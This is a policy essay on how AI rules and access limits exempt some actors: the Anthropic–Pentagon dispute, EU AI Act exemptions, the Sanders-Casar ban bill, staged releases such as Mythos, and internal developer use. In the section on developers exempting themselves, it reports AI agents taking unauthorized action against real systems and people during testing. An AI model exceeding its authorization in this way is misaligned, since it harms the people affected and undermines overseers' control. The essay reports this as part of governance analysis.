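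The limit that held applied only to Claude. The Pentagon could buy similar models from companies that imposed looser limits or none. Suppose four companies sell good enough models, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing to support a particular use. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the buyer probably gets what it wants. In practice refusals are not independent, because each company can see the contract that a rival would win and the penalty that Anthropic suffered.

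Anthropic's stand may still have influenced its competitors. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, and OpenAI said its own deal had much the same limits. Like a government that denies using gas, a company that claims a limit its contract barely contains expects disapproval if it admits to having none. No supplier has described a way for outsiders to check whether that expectation changes what the military does with the models, so its effect is unknown.

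The government's power over Anthropic explains the demand better than the exceptions Anthropic had granted it do. Hegseth applied the same rule to all suppliers, and he could threaten Anthropic both as a buyer and as an official with powers under national security law. An export agency can refuse a chip company a license, but an AI company has to enforce its own limits, and only the courts can protect it if it refuses its own government. The two courts that heard this case reached opposite results.

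Power alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for two years when it had the same legal tools. Its leaders changed in 2025, and the new ones wanted much more from AI, including on classified systems where Claude was already in use. They also had a growing choice of suppliers by then, so a refusal by Anthropic would do less harm to the Pentagon and more to the company. The exceptions probably mattered most because they drew Anthropic into that relationship and determined which limits remained in dispute. The best test would be whether private Pentagon papers from before the fall of 2025 show officials citing the earlier exceptions as a reason to ask for the remaining limits to be lifted.

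## AI laws and access limits that bind some actors and not others

An AI company's usage policy covers only its own models, so a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. A law can bind every supplier, but the governments that write AI laws also run armies and police forces, which they have usually exempted in part.

### Europe's exemptions for soldiers and police

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption covers any kind of organization, including a private firm that builds a targeting system for an army. But if an intelligence agency gives its software to ordinary police, the Act covers what the police do with it.

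The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU legislators had little power to regulate it. A government could still abuse the national security label, but the EU's Court of Justice provides some outside check. In 2020 it ruled, in a case about stored telephone data, that a state does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

The exemption for police is narrower. The Act forbids them to use live facial recognition in public places, which means comparing faces on a camera feed with a list of wanted people, except

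- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people,
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack,
- to find someone suspected of one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and it may allow fewer of them. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without these exceptions, but member governments insisted on them, and the final law needed their consent.

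The EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places took effect in February 2025, and there is little record of how it has been applied. Six weeks later, Hungary's parliament forbade marches like Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a minor offense with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), far less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live identification. Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for matching. This arguably makes the identification retrospective, which the Act restricts much less, but the Act counts matching after a short delay as live to prevent this kind of workaround. More than 100,000 people marched in June 2025 anyway, and the police said they would not fine them.

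Hungary relied on the limits of the definition of live recognition, which it could have done even if the ban had no exceptions. It did not try to widen an exception, for instance by calling the march a terrorist threat. In July 2025, police in the German state of Hesse began live matching around Frankfurt's main station for purposes the exceptions allow, such as finding missing people.

Britain has no such ban, and London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 after scanning more than three million faces. A ban with exceptions therefore seems to restrain police a good deal, although British police may also have been keener on the technology.

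### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

Most countries that regulate AI have also restricted how people use it much more than what it can do. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed places that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and Britain. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

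Schwab and colleagues leave defense and national security out of their survey. They explain that AI laws often exempt these fields, most clearly in the EU's AI Act, and that governments often keep the separate rules secret. The paper therefore shows that security exemptions are common, but not what share of AI bans has one.

Exemptions from bans on AI capabilities are riskier than exemptions from bans on particular uses. If a law lets detectives use face-matching software but forbids shops to use it, the exemption adds nothing to what the shops could do. But if a government bans models that can design a pathogen and exempts its own defense laboratory, someone has to build such a model, and it can then leak. Few countries have had to decide whether to grant an exemption from a capability ban.

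Most of the survey's 24 capability bans are weak. About a fifth are in binding law, compared with about half of the bans on uses, and ten are in the United Arab Emirates. Only one prohibition in the survey concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the capability to carry out cyberattacks. No capability ban sets the level of capability at which it takes effect, so a developer could argue indefinitely about whether a ban applies to its model.

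More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not specify how breaches would be detected. Most of the others leave the regulated party to monitor itself or do not name a monitor, and only about eight name an independent one. Virologists in the United States similarly decided whether their own experiments counted as dangerous. An undetected breach has the same effect as an exemption, but nobody has to justify it.

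### Whom the American proposals would leave free

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 comes much closer to a general ban. According to its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary mentions no exemption for the military or any other agency.

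The bill also covers systems with any one of six warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a clause that bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, "either internally or externally." One warning sign is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

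Even so, the ban might not apply to several groups. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless the text shows otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service in 2019. Unless the bill's definitions settle the question, an agency that built a forbidden system in its own laboratory could argue that the ban did not apply to it. This gap may be small in practice, because the Pentagon mostly buys AI from companies, which the ban would cover.

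The ban would not bind developers abroad either. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it would bind Americans first. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a ban that is permanent and "unilateral."

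The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, but only on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with about 37 billion of its parameters active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The pause would therefore not have covered V3, a strong Chinese model from 2024, even if an American company had built it. Developers have become more efficient since, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable systems each year, whereas a fixed limit on chip performance covers more chips as chips improve.

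After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A general but temporary pause would become a permanent licensing system for developers, raising questions about who gets a license and who lobbies for one.

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw products already in use, because its sponsors describe today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. If that is right, hospitals, banks and the Pentagon would ask for exemptions in the first month, and Congress would have to grant them quickly or people would ignore the law. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Neither version is law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial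 superintelligence*, thought the original was unlikely to pass Congress.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, from June 2026, would bind the military, which other AI laws exempt. Gizmodo reports that it would require a human commander to have the final say over what autonomous weapons do, and would forbid some uses of AI in mass surveillance and with nuclear weapons. It would partly write into law the two limits that Anthropic tried to keep in a contract. Because it would apply to every supplier, the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing companies.

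### Rules for autonomous weapons

After 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding, and the United States had proposed working toward a nonbinding agreement.

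The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflict. It is not yet clear whom the rules will exempt, but police and border guards would probably be free to use weapons that soldiers could not, as they are with tear gas and expanding bullets. The convention also binds only its members, and Iran and North Korea have not joined.

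Decisions under the convention require consensus, so the most reluctant state can limit what the others adopt. The Lieber Institute analysis of the convention recommends forbidding systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating other autonomous functions. Its model is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before the weapon was in normal use and which still allowed laser rangefinders. Banning autonomous weapons that early is already harder. Drones in Ukraine have steered themselves through the last part of an attack when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so any limit would now take a capability away from an army that is using it.

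### Models that go to chosen users first

AI companies have started to release some models in stages, beginning with users they choose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not put it on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose organizations based on how many people depend on their code, and wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

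OpenAI instead let individuals apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which started in February 2026, by verifying their identity, and let companies apply for whole teams. In April it said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Checking identities lets in many more people who defend small organizations, but it doesn't establish what applicants intend to do.

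Anthropic soon wanted to widen its list as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in late April that the company had proposed adding about 70 organizations, for a total of about 120, and that the White House objected. Officials were reportedly worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's use. The supplier pushed to widen the exemption and a privileged user resisted, as the theory of lobbying predicts.

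Unauthorized users also got access almost at once. Bloomberg reported in April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor, and the group had guessed where the model was from the way Anthropic named earlier ones. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group was apparently curious rather than malicious, but it got in through an insider, and any list of trusted users includes insiders of this kind.

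The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of organizations on the list. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking access in any month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak over three months is 30 percent with 12 organizations (1 − 0.99^36), 78 percent with 50, and 97 percent with 120. Such a leak is less serious than the theft of the model itself, because the company can close the account.

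In a June 2026 executive order, the US government also sought access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release, through a voluntary framework. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

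A government that tests models early can find dangers that a company missed or had reason to play down. But this government is also a customer, and early access gives its agencies a month's lead over everyone else. Outsiders cannot check how it uses that position because, according to The Information, it was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. CoCom was also secretive, but it left counts of how many exceptions each member requested and received.

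### Developers who exempt themselves

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it to write code and to build the next model. Staged release is therefore also a ban that exempts the developer, though companies seldom describe it that way.

This exemption matters because the danger does not come only from outside customers, and models can cause trouble without a public release. Schwab and colleagues describe reports from July 2026 in which Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs.

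Internal use may also give developers a growing lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. If METR is right, restricting public access while the developer keeps full access widens the gap between the developer and the public.

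Laws have only begun to address developers' internal use of their own AI models. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that its duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not limit that use. The Sanders and Casar bill would limit it by including the words "internally or externally," which would make the bill one of the few proposals that do not exempt internal use.

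Anthropic has narrowed its own exemption slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The wait gives staff time to find problems before they use the model to help build its successor.

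To illustrate how much such a wait might slow a company, suppose a new model arrives every 91 days and doubles the speed of research compared with working without AI. Without a wait, the company does 182 days' worth of unaided research between releases. If it has to work without AI during a 14-day wait, it does 14 + 77 × 2 = 168 days' worth, a loss of 8 percent. But researchers can keep using the previous model. If that model already makes them 1.8 times as fast, the loss is only 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days' worth, or 1.5 percent. The wait slows research most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when testing matters most.

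At the same time, Anthropic announced a larger delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both measures are voluntary, and no outsider can enforce them. Anthropic's competitors have made no matching promise about their research, so the company has to decide how long to keep waiting while they proceed.

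### One project allowed to continue

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose replacing these exemptions with a single one, for an international body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, mainly by limiting the computing power used to train a model.

The proposal addresses Schelling's worry about blurred lines well. If only one institution may do large training runs, any large run elsewhere is a breach, and inspectors don't have to determine its purpose. A single project would have no rival to beat, so it could stop for months to fix a problem. Governments that would refuse to give up the technology might accept a share in a common project, much as non-nuclear states accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for its promise of peaceful technology.

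But the consortium would hold the most dangerous models in the world, and a thief would need to break into only one place. Staff who left would take their knowledge with them. Whoever controlled the consortium would have an advantage over every other government and company, with no competitor to limit abuse. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gave this concentration of power as its main reason against merging American and allied efforts into one project. It was unsure whether a merger would slow the race or improve security.

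Outsiders might not tolerate such a project, particularly if it were national or limited to allies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate AI alone. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. The United States now shows little interest in sharing. Roll Call quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and reports his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

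A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations for every government and company until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. Because it exempts nobody, it avoids both the resentment and the single target for thieves. But it offers states only safety in return for giving up AI progress, so they may be less willing to sign.

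### How AI differs from weapons

All of these proposals borrow from arms control, which fits AI poorly because private companies develop AI and software is hard to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes so fast that a treaty could be out of date before negotiators finished it.

An exemption is hard to enforce if inspectors can't tell what is exempt from what is banned. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. That exemption could hold because experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument yet does this for AI. Researchers who study the inside of models can't show conclusively whether a model is dangerous, so an inspector might be unable to tell an exempt model from a forbidden one.

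AI can be easier to control than weapons after a sale, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can still monitor, limit or cut off a customer, while a government can't disable artillery shells that a buyer misuses. The company can also give an exemption an end date that takes effect without anyone having to return anything. It loses these powers over a downloadable model such as Llama, and has less of them on classified networks.

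Access limits also matter less as other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that openly available models were about three months behind the best ones on average. The software firms that Anthropic chose for early access may therefore have had a few months to fix their code before people without early access could use a model of similar strength. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, by contrast, still have most of their advantage after half a century.
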